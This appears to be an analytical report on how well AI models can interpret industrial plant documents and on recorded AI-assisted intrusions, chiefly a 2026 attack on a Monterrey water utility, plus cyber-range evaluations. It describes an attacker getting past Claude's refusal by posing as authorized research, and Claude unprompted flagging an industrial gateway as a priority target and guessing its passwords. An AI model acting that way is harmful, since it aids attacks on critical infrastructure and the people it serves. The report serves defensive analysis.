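Since 2025, several teams have tested language models on P&IDs, control logic and operator screens, mostly hoping to save engineers time. They worked with legitimate files and usually knew the right answers, so their results show what AI can do with good material.

Understanding a plant from its files takes three abilities. The first is extracting facts from a single document, such as the design pressure of a pump. The second is linking the same part across documents, for example by recognizing that a pump on the P&ID appears under another name in a controller program. The third is inferring how the plant behaves, such as what happens to a tank when that pump stops. Researchers have measured extraction fairly often, inference in a limited way, and linking hardly at all, although the water-tank study by Green and colleagues suggests that linking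 takes much of an attacker's time.

### How a drawing becomes a graph

Most work on piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs) turns the drawing into a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges. Tanks, pumps, valves and instruments become nodes, and pipes and signal lines become edges. Each node can also include details such as a tag or a design pressure. A computer can then find what feeds a tank by following the edges backward from it.

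*Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)* (Alimin, Schulze Balhorn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a temperature control loop. One edge leads from the temperature sensor on a tank to a controller, another from the controller to an actuator, and a third to the valve that the actuator moves. The valve regulates the coolant in a heat exchanger, which cools the liquid before it reaches the tank.

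The conversion is easy if the drawing is machine-readable. Files in DEXPI, a common standard for such drawings, list every component and connection, so ordinary software can build the graph without image recognition. The main problem is too much detail. The Delft University of Technology team converted a one-page sample drawing with one tank, two pumps and two heat exchangers, and got 212 nodes and 405 edges because the file also lists small parts such as nozzles. They removed or merged the minor items, which left 53 nodes and 57 edges.

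A scanned drawing contains only marks on a page, so software has to recognize each symbol, read each label, decide which label belongs to which symbol, and follow every line through crossings and junctions. A small gap in a line can make the software miss a connection, and a mistake in an early step carries over into the later ones. Symbols and drafting habits differ between companies, so a program that works on one contractor's drawings may fail on another's.

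*GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (Alimin and Schweidtmann, 2026) reports that most industrial P&IDs are still PDFs or paper drawings. An intruder who copies drawings from an office server will therefore usually get the kind that is harder for AI to read.

### Questions about a single drawing

In their 2025 paper, Alimin and colleagues gave five language models the graph of the sample drawing and asked three questions in plain language. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed all 11 valves with their specifications, a smaller Claude model listed 9, and the smallest model couldn't answer.

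Describing the process from inlet to outlet was harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the whole description right from the condensed graph, but went wrong halfway through when given the full graph. GPT-4o got 90 percent of the description right from the condensed graph and 80 percent from the full one. These percentages are rough because they come from one drawing and one question, but they suggest that irrelevant detail can lead a model to make mistakes even when the graph contains every fact it needs.

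The team also asked for safety recommendations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave six that referred to specific equipment and six generic ones. It sensibly pointed out that a reciprocating pump can cause pressure pulses. But it also suggested adding instruments "at more critical points" without naming the points, which the team called correct but not particularly useful.

In their 2026 paper, Alimin and Schweidtmann used the same sample drawing again to test about a dozen models on 19 questions. They compared a high-resolution image, the machine-readable file, and graphs with different levels of detail. The table gives GPT-5's scores, on a scale where 1 is best.

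| Task | Questions | Image | Machine-readable file | Condensed graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one item | 8 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| List several items | 2 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Trace a path | 5 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Infer an effect | 3 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Describe the whole process | 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 19 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The image gave the worst results on every task, and the gap was widest where the answer had to be exact or complete. Misread text was a common cause. In an answer that otherwise sounded fine, Claude 3.5 Haiku misread the pressure at which a safety valve opens, which is worse for an engineer or an attacker than an obvious failure.

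GPT-5 did better at inferring effects than at looking things up, but its high inference scores are weak evidence that it understood this particular plant. One of the inference questions asks what would happen if the heating fluid in a heat exchanger got hotter than its design temperature. A model can work out much of the answer from general chemical engineering, whereas it can only get a pump's flow rate from the drawing.

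The scoring was also generous. A language model, GPT-5-mini, graded each answer for correctness, completeness, relevance and coherence, and the researchers averaged the four grades. The answer with the wrong safety-valve pressure got 0.2 for correctness but 0.6 for relevance. A score of 0.76 therefore probably means that fewer than 76 percent of the answers were right. The researchers compared the grader with another automatic measure but not with human graders. GPT-5-mini also graded its own answers, so its good result on images (0.83, ahead of GPT-5) may partly reflect bias toward its own style.

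With the condensed graph, GPT-5-mini scored 0.91 on average, taking about 24 seconds and costing less than half a cent per question. The tests date from September 2025, and newer models would probably do better. But the sample drawing was unusually easy, and Alimin and Schweidtmann warn that industrial P&IDs are far denser, with smaller text and symbols, which may reduce accuracy further.

### Recovering the connections from a picture

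In *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026), Zhu, Duong and colleagues at Imperial College London used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to try to recover whole graphs from images. They tested it on two P&IDs, one of a plant that separates nitrogen from air and a larger one that they introduce as a system for removing sulfur from flue gas. They cut each image into eight pieces so the model could make out the details, and ran every test ten times.

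In the simplest method, the model looked at pieces of the drawing and produced the whole graph at once. In the other method, the model read only the tags, and a separate copy of it then worked out the connections without seeing the drawing. In the best version, the second copy also received a short description of the process and a document of general design rules, such as how engineers usually name valves and arrange control loops.

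| Method | Nitrogen plant: tags / connections correct | Larger plant: tags / connections correct |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 86% / 56% | 78% / 59% |
| One step, with process description | 87% / 60% | 78% / 67% |
| Two steps, without design rules | 100% / 50% | 100% / 38% |
| Two steps, with process description and design rules | 100% / 81% | Nearly 100% / 74% |

The model read almost all the tags in these drawings correctly when that was its only task. Connections were much harder. The nitrogen plant drawing has 38 tags and 53 connections, and even the best graph of it needed 24 corrections on average. Only about ten of the real connections were missing or wrong, so many of the other corrections were probably for connections the model had made up.

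The best method found 74 to 81 percent of the connections without tracing the lines. It relied on the assumption that engineers had built the plant in the usual way and named its parts consistently, so a list of well-chosen tags reveals a lot about a plant's layout. But the same method is likely to fail wherever a plant is unusual. In the water system that Green and colleagues studied, the sensor that bypassed the main controller was a local arrangement that design rules would get wrong. The Imperial team didn't report whether the errors clustered around unusual features.

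The newest models have the same weakness on simpler diagrams. *Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,200 computer-generated diagrams of six kinds, including electrical circuits, networks and food webs, but not P&IDs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 both scored about 97 percent at identifying the items. GPT-5.6 scored 81 percent on connections. That score, called F1, penalizes both missing and invented connections, so it isn't directly comparable with the Imperial percentages. The diagrams average only about 13 items and 23 connections, far fewer than a typical P&ID.

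Guo's team also trained a small open model on 18,000 similar diagrams with known answers. Its connection score doubled from 46 to 92 percent, better than any of the large commercial models they tested. On diagrams from another source, it scored only 69 percent for one style and 53 percent for another, and the large models did better. So specialized training can help a lot, but mainly on drawings that resemble the training set. A training set of P&IDs would be hard to build because companies keep most real ones confidential.

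Hirtreiter, Schulze Balhorn and Schweidtmann (2022), in *Towards automatic generation of control structures for Process Flow Diagrams*, trained a small model to add controls to diagrams that lacked them. On artificial diagrams, the right answer was among the model's top five suggestions 89 percent of the time. On real diagrams, the right answer was never in the top five, even after extra training on 250 real diagrams. Today's models are much more capable, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a high score on artificial diagrams carries over to those of a working plant.

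### A printout of 6,979 pages

The most realistic study comes from GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and their controllers. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant now in use at two gas power plants. It helps engineers trace which programmed conditions could have caused an alarm or an emergency shutdown, a task that can take hours by hand. The plants don't let engineering data leave the site, so the assistant runs on a local server.

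The team started with a PDF printout of one turbine controller's logic because engineers routinely exchange such printouts. They used an image-reading model to list the logic blocks, signals, connections and equations on all 6,979 pages, then combined the results into a graph. The output from individual pages looked plausible, which encouraged them to continue.

Over the whole document, only 51 percent of the connections the model reported were real. 97 percent of its block names were correct, but only 33 percent of its signal names matched the controller's. It copied 36 percent of the equations exactly, compared with 75 percent on a sample of 100 pages, although its other scores were slightly lower on the sample. Fu and Gabriel tried Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro only on the 100 pages, where 24 percent of the connections it reported were real and it got 4 percent of the equations right. They couldn't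 measure how many real connections either model had missed.

Some of the errors came from the document. About 65 percent of the pages weren't diagrams, but the model reported components on them anyway. It also handled one page at a time, so it lost connections that continued on another page. Other errors were misreadings, such as leaving out a term in an equation or the word "not". Leaving out "not" reverses a condition, so a rule that stops a pump when a tank is empty could appear to stop it when the tank isn't empty.

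When the method failed, the team asked controls engineers where the printout came from and learned that the programming software could export the same logic as a table listing every block and connection. Ordinary software turned that table into a graph in under ten seconds, whereas the model had needed about three hours on four powerful processors. The graph for all seven controllers at the plant, with more than 221,000 nodes, took less than 30 seconds.

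Fu and Gabriel's main lesson is to look for the authoritative source before choosing a model. They advise teams to find out which software produced a document, ask the engineers what else it can export, and check whether the document is a primary source or only a picture of one. They think this also applies to P&IDs and electrical diagrams. A model is still useful for information that exists only on paper, but teams shouldn't use one to infer relationships that another file already records.

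The format of a stolen file could matter more than the quality of the intruder's AI. An intruder who took the original engineering data wouldn't need AI to rebuild the connections, because software could read them directly. One who stole a PDF may not know that the export exists, and he usually has nobody to ask. Even GE Vernova's researchers, working on their own company's controllers, didn't know about it at first.

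A file that accurately describes one version of a plant can also be wrong for the next. The GE Vernova team rebuilds its graph from a new export whenever the control logic changes, and never mixes records from different versions. Block names can also be ambiguous, and one appears in more than 150 places in a single controller's logic. In such cases, the assistant prompts the engineer to specify the block.

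Even with perfect data, the team got better results by limiting what the language model did. In an earlier version, the model decided how to search the graph. In the final version, fixed software does the searching, and the model mainly interprets the question and explains what the software found. Another AI model graded the answers to 40 test questions, and the average score for correctness rose from 85 percent with the earlier version to 94 percent with the final one. The earlier version also retrieved noticeably different parts of the graph when the team repeated a question, which makes it risky to rely on a single answer. All 40 questions were about the surroundings of one alarm, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

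### Reading operator screens

Researchers have done less with operator screens. *AI-Enhanced Operator Assistance for UNICOS Applications* (Tam, 2025) describes a student project at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The project built an assistant for the system that runs much of the site's industrial equipment. The system's screens show a device's state as a small group of letters, colors and symbols, which operators sometimes have to look up in the documentation.

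Tam's assistant reads the symbols from an image and then searches CERN's documentation for their meaning. In the instructions, Tam tells the model that its own knowledge is "insufficient for this task" and that it must use the documents. A letter or color on CERN's screens can mean something else at another site, so a model relying on general knowledge could easily give a confident wrong answer.

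At first the model often misread small images, especially where symbols overlapped. Tam fixed this by enlarging each image fourfold with another AI program. He could also hide everything else on the screen before capturing a symbol, and the assistant could query live data to find which devices affected one another. Someone with a stolen screen capture could enlarge it, but they couldn't hide the other items on the screen or query the plant's live data. Without the site's documentation, they also might not know what the symbols meant. Tam calls his evaluation preliminary, so the project shows that such an assistant is feasible, but not how often it is right.

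### Linking the same part across documents

The closest thing to a test of linking is *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026). It tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, on drawings from repair manuals for US military vehicles and equipment. In these drawings, small numbers point to the parts, and a separate table explains each number.

In one test, the models had to list the parts from the drawing alone. They found between 61 and 87 percent of the numbered parts, and Claude Opus 4.7 found the most. Their descriptions matched the manual's wording poorly, partly because they wrote "self-locking nut" where the manual has "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE". The difference in wording hardly matters to a mechanic, but it could matter to software that links records by exact name.

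In the other test, the models answered 60 questions written by an expert about 12 drawings, and saw each drawing together with its tables. All the models were better at looking up a single fact than at reasoning from several. The researchers treat this as only an early indication because the test covers so few drawings.

Linking is also much easier in a repair manual than in a plant. The manual's publisher gave each part the same number in the drawing and the table so that readers could match them. A plant's P&ID, controller program and historian may come from different companies in different decades, and the same valve may have a different name in each. Nearly 90 percent of Kumar's drawings show how parts fit together, and only a few show wiring or fluid systems.

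Fu and Gabriel's failed attempt offers some indirect evidence about plant files. The labels on the PDF often differed from the names inside the controller, which helps explain why so few of the signal names were right. A model could read a label correctly and still be unable to match it to the controller's logic. Names are also unlikely to match between documents from unrelated suppliers, since they often differed even between a printout and the software that produced it.

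None of these studies gave a model a mixed set of P&IDs, programs, screens and procedures from one plant and measured how many parts it linked correctly. The 6,979-page printout was a single document about one controller. A proper test would need a complete set of documents with the correct links already known.

### Inferring how the plant behaves

There is better evidence that AI can infer what a controller does, at least for small programs. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude the names and recorded values of a controller's inputs and outputs, and asked it to write a program that behaves the same way. This could help plants that have lost the original source code replace old controllers or detect tampering.

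Claude's version reproduced the recording exactly for 43 of 47 test programs. On new inputs of the same kind, it agreed with the original program in an average of 94 percent of the controller's cycles. A conventional method without a language model matched the recordings about as well but fell to 40 percent on new inputs, so Claude's versions had evidently captured some of the programs' structure rather than just reproducing the recorded data.

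Most of the remaining errors concerned behavior that the recording didn't include. When Chang and Khan used inputs designed to trigger rare events, such as a reset after a fault, average agreement dropped to 83 percent. One program that had looked perfect dropped to 13 percent. For the 31 programs with imperfect results on rare events, they added a recording of such events and tried again. Agreement on further rare events rose from 80 to 98 percent, so the main limit had been missing evidence rather than the model's ability.

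Months of historian data stolen from a well-run plant may contain no emergency shutdowns, so a model could learn the daily routine well and still get the safeguards wrong. An attacker who wants to damage equipment needs to understand the safeguards most. The experiment's recordings also had ten readings a second, while historian data usually has one. The test programs were short and covered things like alarms, traffic lights and interlocks.

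Knowing what a controller does is also only part of knowing what the plant does. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the rest, although it had models write controller programs rather than read them. The programs ran in a simulated plant with moving equipment. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 percent of the easy cases but only 25 percent of the hard ones, in which more parts of the control system depended on one another. A model might follow a complicated program more easily than it could write one, but the drop suggests that models still have difficulty keeping track of many interacting parts.

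Engineering files don't always show why a shutdown happened. Fu and Gabriel replayed an emergency shutdown from October 2025 in which the controller had detected that a valve's actual position didn't match its commanded one. The control logic showed which conditions could have triggered the shutdown, but not which one did. Only the recorded measurements showed that the valve had received a command to move and hadn't moved.

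### Why stolen files would be harder to read

An intruder is likely to get only some of the documents. The Delft sample, by contrast, was a complete page with its specification tables, and Fu and Gabriel had every page of their printout. Fu and Gabriel still lost connections between pages, and an intruder with half the pages could lose many more without knowing it. None of the P&ID and control-logic studies tested how quickly results get worse as documents are removed.

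Outdated files are a separate problem that reading tests can't detect. The researchers marked each answer against the drawing or the exported logic, not against the physical plant. A model that read a ten-year-old P&ID perfectly would get full marks even if half the equipment on it had since been replaced. Better AI doesn't help much unless another document in the collection shows the change.

Missing or cryptic labels would hurt the best-performing methods most. The Imperial team chose drawings with consistent tags, and the second half of its method relied almost entirely on them. The method might do badly with a site code like Krotofil's "TMHS KQP536NR", or with a controller's copy of a program if the comments are missing.

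The hardest problem may be that a thief can't check the answers. Fu and Gabriel found their errors because they later got the exact export and could compare their results with it. Plant engineers can also check a live reading or inspect the valve. A thief without access to the plant can only check whether the documents agree with one another, and two drawings may agree because someone copied one from the other.

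Small error rates add up quickly. If a model gets 80 percent of connections right and its errors are independent, it will get a chain of five connections entirely right only about a third of the time. An attacker who wanted to stop a pump might need just one or two connections, which an experienced engineer could check on the drawing. But someone who needed to know every safeguard around a vessel would have to get many connections right, including ones that the drawing might not show.

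The P&ID studies also don't show how much AI would add to what such an engineer could do alone. Neither the Delft team nor the Imperial team timed people on the same tasks, and Fu and Gabriel didn't measure whether their assistant helped staff respond faster. Someone who already reads P&IDs for a living might only work faster with AI. A novice might get answers he couldn't have found himself, but he would be less able to recognize the wrong ones.

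## What intruders have used AI for in industrial intrusions

Intruders rarely leave a record of what they gave an AI model and what it answered, but one who broke into a Mexican water utility in January 2026 left much of one behind. The recovered material contains strong evidence that AI helped him find an industrial system and attack its login page, but no sign that it helped him understand how the utility's pumps and tanks worked.

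The utility provides water and drainage in the Monterrey area. It was one target in a campaign against Mexican government organizations from December 2025 to February 2026. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude throughout, along with OpenAI's GPT models.

### The gateway at the Monterrey water utility

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials in late February 2026 and brought in Dragos to study the intrusion at the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly attack scripts that AI had written, and summarized its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

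Claude did most of the technical work. It planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and corrected them when they failed. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker wrote to it in Spanish and told it to act as an elite hacker. Claude objected at first, but SC Media reports that the attacker got around this by presenting the work as authorized security research.

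By January the attacker was inside the utility's office network, and he had Claude survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between plant equipment and office software and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. The attacker hadn't asked it to look for industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. But Claude recognized what the gateway was for, rated it valuable because the utility was critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target.

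The gateway's login page required only a password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and other public material, compiled a list of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guessing. Every attempt failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that he reached any control system or saw any of the utility's operations.

It is less clear who decided to attack the gateway. Dragos describes Claude as acting independently, but Help Net Security reports that the attacker had been looking for data to steal and told Claude to go after the gateway once he learned about it. If so, a person chose the target after the AI suggested it.

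Recognizing the gateway was probably not very difficult. Someone who had noticed its name could have looked it up in a few minutes. But this attacker wasn't looking for industrial equipment and, as far as Dragos could tell, knew little about it, so he might have passed over the server. Many more criminals break into office networks than know anything about industrial plants. If AI routinely points out industrial systems to them, utilities could face attacks from people who would otherwise have stolen only customer records.

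Dragos also thinks AI made the attacker much faster. Claude wrote and kept revising a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for working inside a network. The techniques in the program were all publicly known. Within two days, Claude also turned a basic tool for controlling hacked computers into a finished one. Dragos estimates that such work would traditionally take days or weeks instead of hours. The estimate comes from experienced investigators and is plausible, but nobody had a person do the same job for comparison.

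Accounts of the case differ in some details. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* gives the dates of the whole campaign as the dates of the attack on the utility, but Dragos places that attack in January. Gambit counts nine government victims, while Dragos counts 11. Dragos found no overlap with any group it already tracked, so it gave the activity a temporary label, TAT26-12. The attacker's consistent use of Spanish is one of the few clues to his identity.

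### What the AI companies said

OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had carried out the campaign with other companies' models. It acknowledged that he had also used its GPT-4.1 model for "analysis and summarization of content gathered from the compromised systems". It said such analysis can equally support legitimate security work, and that it had banned the accounts.

*Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a news report in which an Anthropic representative said the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. The representative added that the company trains Claude on examples of malicious use and that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes probes that can disrupt misuse. Neither company disputed the main findings, and Anthropic has added little to them. Its September report, *Detecting and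 countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 but doesn't include Monterrey among its cyber cases.

### What the models read

The Monterrey attacker used AI to read several kinds of material, which differ greatly in what they could reveal about a plant.

| Material | What AI did with it | What it could reveal about the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the network survey | Picked out the gateway | Where an industrial system meets the office network |
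| Manufacturer's documentation | Looked for ways to log in | How the product works at any customer's site |
| Data stolen during the wider campaign | Analyzed and summarized it | Depends on the files, and the published accounts don't list the utility's |
| The utility's drawings, project files and procedures | No reported use | Its pipes, controls and safeguards |

The manufacturer's documentation is the easiest of these to mistake for knowledge of the plant. It describes a product that many companies use, so it might contain a default password, but it could not show which pump fills which tank in Monterrey.

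OpenAI's statement describes the use closest to document synthesis, in which GPT-4.1 summarized stolen content. GPT-4.1 wasn't OpenAI's best model at the time, so an attacker evidently doesn't need the latest AI to sort through a large amount of stolen data. That data could have included engineering files, because plants often keep drawings on office servers and the attacker was copying data from several office systems at once. But neither Dragos' summary nor SecurityWeek's account of its full report mentions wiring diagrams, P&IDs or project files, and most of the data known to have been stolen in the campaign was government records.

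The AI did combine scattered information about computer networks. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said in Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* that the AI produced thousands of detailed reports on which internal systems the operator should attack next and which credentials to use. Someone could presumably use AI the same way on a folder of plant documents.

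However, AI is well suited to attacking networks because the attacker can check its answers. A wrong password fails at once, and a faulty script returns an error that the model can use to correct it. Much of Claude's speed in this campaign came from repeatedly testing and correcting its work this way. A thief trying to interpret a P&ID gets no such feedback.

Help Net Security goes too far in arguing that Claude, by recognizing the gateway, supplied the knowledge that attackers on industrial systems usually lack. Recognizing that a server leads to a water system takes far less engineering knowledge than working out how to wreck a compressor, and it is useful much earlier in an attack.

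Anthropic's September report describes a closer parallel, though it doesn't involve a plant. A Russian-speaking espionage group, which Anthropic connects to public reporting on the state-linked group Midnight Blizzard, stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Over several days, the group reverse-engineered the kit and worked out the product's architecture, hardware parts list and suppliers. It also found details of an unannounced product.

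The group did technical reconstruction from stolen files, and Anthropic says it used AI at every point in its operations. But the specific uses Anthropic lists are reconnaissance, breaking in, collecting and organizing data, and keeping access, and it doesn't say how much of the reverse engineering AI did. The work took days even though the group had a complete and presumably current package for one product, which is a much better starting point than old drawings and project files from several contractors.

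### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On August 19, 2026, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the US Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned that attackers were using AI to prepare attacks on Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), covers models from the old S7-200 to the current S7-1500, including safety versions. Among them is the S7-300, on which Green, Knowles and colleagues had demonstrated PCaaD. The most targeted sectors include manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food.

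The attackers look for poorly protected controllers that are reachable from the internet. According to the agencies, the attackers use AI to turn public information about the controllers into attack scripts and to revise those scripts quickly. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory, configuration and program. They resemble ordinary monitoring tools, so security staff may overlook them.

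The agencies also say the attackers read controllers "to understand target environments" before causing disruption. This passage comes closest in the advisory to describing process comprehension, and it doesn't mention AI. The attackers might be giving the programs they read to a language model, but they might equally be reading them by hand or saving them for later. A program copied from a controller usually lacks the engineer's comments, so an attacker would have good reason to want help understanding it.

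The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts. They don't give figures for the time saved or explain how they know AI wrote the scripts. They do have access to intelligence they can't publish, and they have no product to sell. But outsiders can't check the claim or tell how much slower the attackers would have been without AI.

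The advisory names no attacker or victims. It describes reconnaissance and the development of attack capabilities, which the agencies think are probably preparation for disruption. They had earlier warned that an Iranian-affiliated group copied project files from controllers and then altered the programs, causing disruption, but they didn't say that AI was used to decide what to alter.

The news article *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) linked the Siemens warning to that summer's attacks on US water systems, reporting that the type of controller in the advisory had played a key role in them. Markus Mueller, of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain such devices or study technical manuals before they could attack them successfully. Other experts she interviewed said that with AI, attackers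 now need much less time and expertise.

They are describing knowledge of equipment, which AI is well placed to supply. The manuals for a Siemens controller are public, and many sites use the same models, so a script that works at one site may well work at another. Knowledge of a particular plant isn't public and doesn't carry over to other sites. The harm so far also looks like the work of people who can reach a controller but don't understand much about the plant behind it. Sabin reports changes in water pressure in some towns and precautionary advice to boil water, and describes the disruption as limited.

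That may not reassure small utilities. John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, told SC Media that a typical Midwestern water utility has one IT person responsible for everything from email to the controllers. An attacker with a cheap, repeatable script can try it on hundreds of such utilities and doesn't need any particular attempt to succeed.

### Do engineers' questions end up helping attackers?

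Kaspersky has suggested that attackers could also gain plant knowledge through AI without stealing drawings. According to Help Net Security, Kaspersky says industrial companies are putting their control-system problems into public AI models, and it expects the knowledge that accumulates there to be used against them eventually.

The first half is plausible, since an engineer who can't fix a fault will be tempted to paste controller code into a chatbot on his phone. But the article gives no figures for how often this happens, and some companies avoid it, including the owners of the gas power plants in Fu and Gabriel's study.

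The second half depends on several more conditions. The provider has to train a later model on the conversation, and whether it does depends on its policies and the type of account. The model then has to retain the details, which is unlikely for something as obscure as one plant's tag names if they appear in only a handful of chats. An attacker also has to ask the right question and be able to tell whether the answer comes from the training data or is made up.

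General know-how is much more likely to survive this process. If thousands of engineers discuss why compressors fail, a model could get better at explaining it. But it can already learn a lot of that from textbooks, manuals and public forums, so it is hard to tell how much private conversations would add. None of the cases above depended on them. The manufacturer's documentation that Claude read for the Monterrey attacker was available to anyone, and the Siemens attackers worked from public information.

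A more direct danger is theft of the conversations themselves. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who steal customers' login sessions for AI services and sell them. Another group offered cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' account credentials. An engineer who used such a service to ask about an interlock would be sending the question through criminals' computers, and anyone who took over the engineer's real account might be able to read old chats. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone has obtained plant information this way. But a stolen chat would expose one plant's details intact, along with the engineer's own explanation of the problem, which is far more useful to an attacker than whatever a model might absorb in training.

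Kaspersky's advice to worry about what staff type into chatbots seems sound, but its prediction about how attackers will get that information is weakly supported. Companies should probably treat a chat that contains controller code as another copy of the project file.

### Evidence from careless attackers and interested companies

Most of this evidence is available because attackers were careless. Gambit could study the Mexican campaign because it obtained the attacker's materials. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned about a related campaign partly because the attackers had left a chat interface for AI models open to the internet. That campaign also hit water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. More skilled attackers presumably secure their servers, so the known cases may overrepresent beginners who rely heavily on AI and make mistakes with it.

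The recovered material is also stronger evidence in some cases than in others. At Monterrey, Dragos had the scripts and enough other material to reconstruct what Claude had recommended. Unit 42 has weaker evidence, and infers the use of AI from a series of numbered scripts with successive fixes and from the chat interface on the attackers' server. It reports that the attackers' prompt history was exposed but quotes none of it. The inference is reasonable but far from certain, because people working without AI also number their scripts and fix them by trial and error.

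Even a full log of the conversation wouldn't show what the attacker already knew. Dragos writes in its article that he "did not demonstrate meaningful knowledge" of industrial systems. But on the download page for the full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, Dragos says outright that he had no such knowledge and that the AI provided it. Dragos also advertises the report as the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment, although the attacker never got past the login page.

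Dragos sells the kind of monitoring its article recommends, so the recommendation deserves more skepticism than the findings. The article concludes that current AI gives attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, and that AI isn't yet carrying out attacks on its own in this field. Dragos would have left out these conclusions if it only wanted to frighten customers.

The number of reports on Monterrey makes the evidence look broader than it is. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a warning from WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing body, repeats the finding that the attacker pursued the gateway within hours, but it cites Dragos as its source. SC Media reports that two other alleged victims, Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute, dismissed the claimed breaches. Their denials don't directly affect the evidence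 about the gateway, but they are a reminder that an attacker's files can overstate his success, particularly if an AI model wrote the progress reports.

AI companies can see some activity that nobody else can, but only on their own services. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3 percent of 832 accounts in Anthropic's data used AI to write malware, while 6.5 percent used it to help move through networks they had broken into. The firm cautions that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

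All these methods are bad at detecting the use that matters most here, which is interpreting stolen engineering documents. An intruder who has copied a plant's drawings can study them with a model on his own computer, where neither the victim nor an AI company would see anything. If he uses a commercial service, a request to explain a P&ID looks like ordinary engineering work and is less likely to raise suspicion than a request for malware. The lack of any known case is therefore only weak evidence that intruders aren't doing it.

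## Testing whether AI can turn a plant's documents into understanding

In Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), experts claim that AI drastically reduces the time hackers need to understand industrial systems. A fairly simple experiment could check whether the reduction is that large, at least for stolen documents. Researchers would give two groups the same files from a plant, let only one group use AI, and measure how long each group took to understand how the plant works. The best-known tests of AI on industrial systems instead measure whether a model can plan or carry out an attack, and their scores don't isolate how well it pieces together information from documents.

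### Attacks on simulated and laboratory systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built "Cooling Tower", a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Some of the steps take place in ordinary IT systems. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this simulation and on a 32-step attack on a corporate network.

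The early results on Cooling Tower were poor. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 1.4 of the seven steps when allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. With 10 million tokens, the best average was 0.1.

Two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also failed to finish. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, they got stuck on the IT steps that come before the control system. Their failure is therefore little evidence that they couldn't understand industrial controls.

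In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's statement that no model had completed it before. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, but the result is still a big change from an average of 1.4 steps.

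A model that completes the simulation must have worked out something about the control system, but the number of completed steps doesn't show whether it did so by reading files, examining the live system or trial and error. The conditions were also easier than in many real networks. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI began building its own simulations partly because ready-made hacking challenges were unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. Yet the tests of GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview had no active defenders, and the models faced no consequences for setting off alarms.

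Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting company and defense contractor, tested AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. The laboratory imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices that include controllers, operator screens, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models met all eight of the company's objectives, and in one run a model went from breaching the outer defenses to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). People had to approve any physical action beforehand.

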